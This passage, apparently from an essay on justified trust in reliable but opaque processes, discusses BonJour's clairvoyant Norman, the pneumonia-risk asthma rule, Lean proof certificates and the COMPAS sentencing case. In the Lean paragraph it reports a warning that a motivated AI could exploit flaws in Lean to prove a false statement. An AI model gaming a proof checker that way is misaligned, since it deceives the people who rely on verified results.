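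Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but it seems irrational for him to hold it. A doctor who uses a well-tested classifier is better placed, because she knows its record. She can give as her reason that it was right about 95 of the last 100 lesions like this one, and a colleague can dispute that. But this reason is about the classifier, and it doesn't tell her what about this patient's skin points to cancer.

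A record can also mislead. In the 1990s researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate. Another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so using the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. Testing on past patients couldn't expose the mistake, since the prediction was accurate for them, but any doctor who read the rule could see that something was wrong. The researchers decided against using the network because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it that nobody had noticed.

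Trust in Lean also rests partly on its track record. Aaronson noted in November 2026 that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had. He also warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit remaining flaws in Lean to prove a false statement. But Lean's record is a safer guide to new proofs than a medical system's record is to new patients, because the kernel applies the same few rules to every proof, and people can examine those rules or run a different checker.

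A program's record of accurate predictions may not be enough to justify relying on it in court. A judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its maker kept the calculation secret, and Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, holding that judges may consider such scores as long as they don't treat them as decisive. Loomis could correct false information about himself used in the score, but he couldn't dispute how the program had weighed it.
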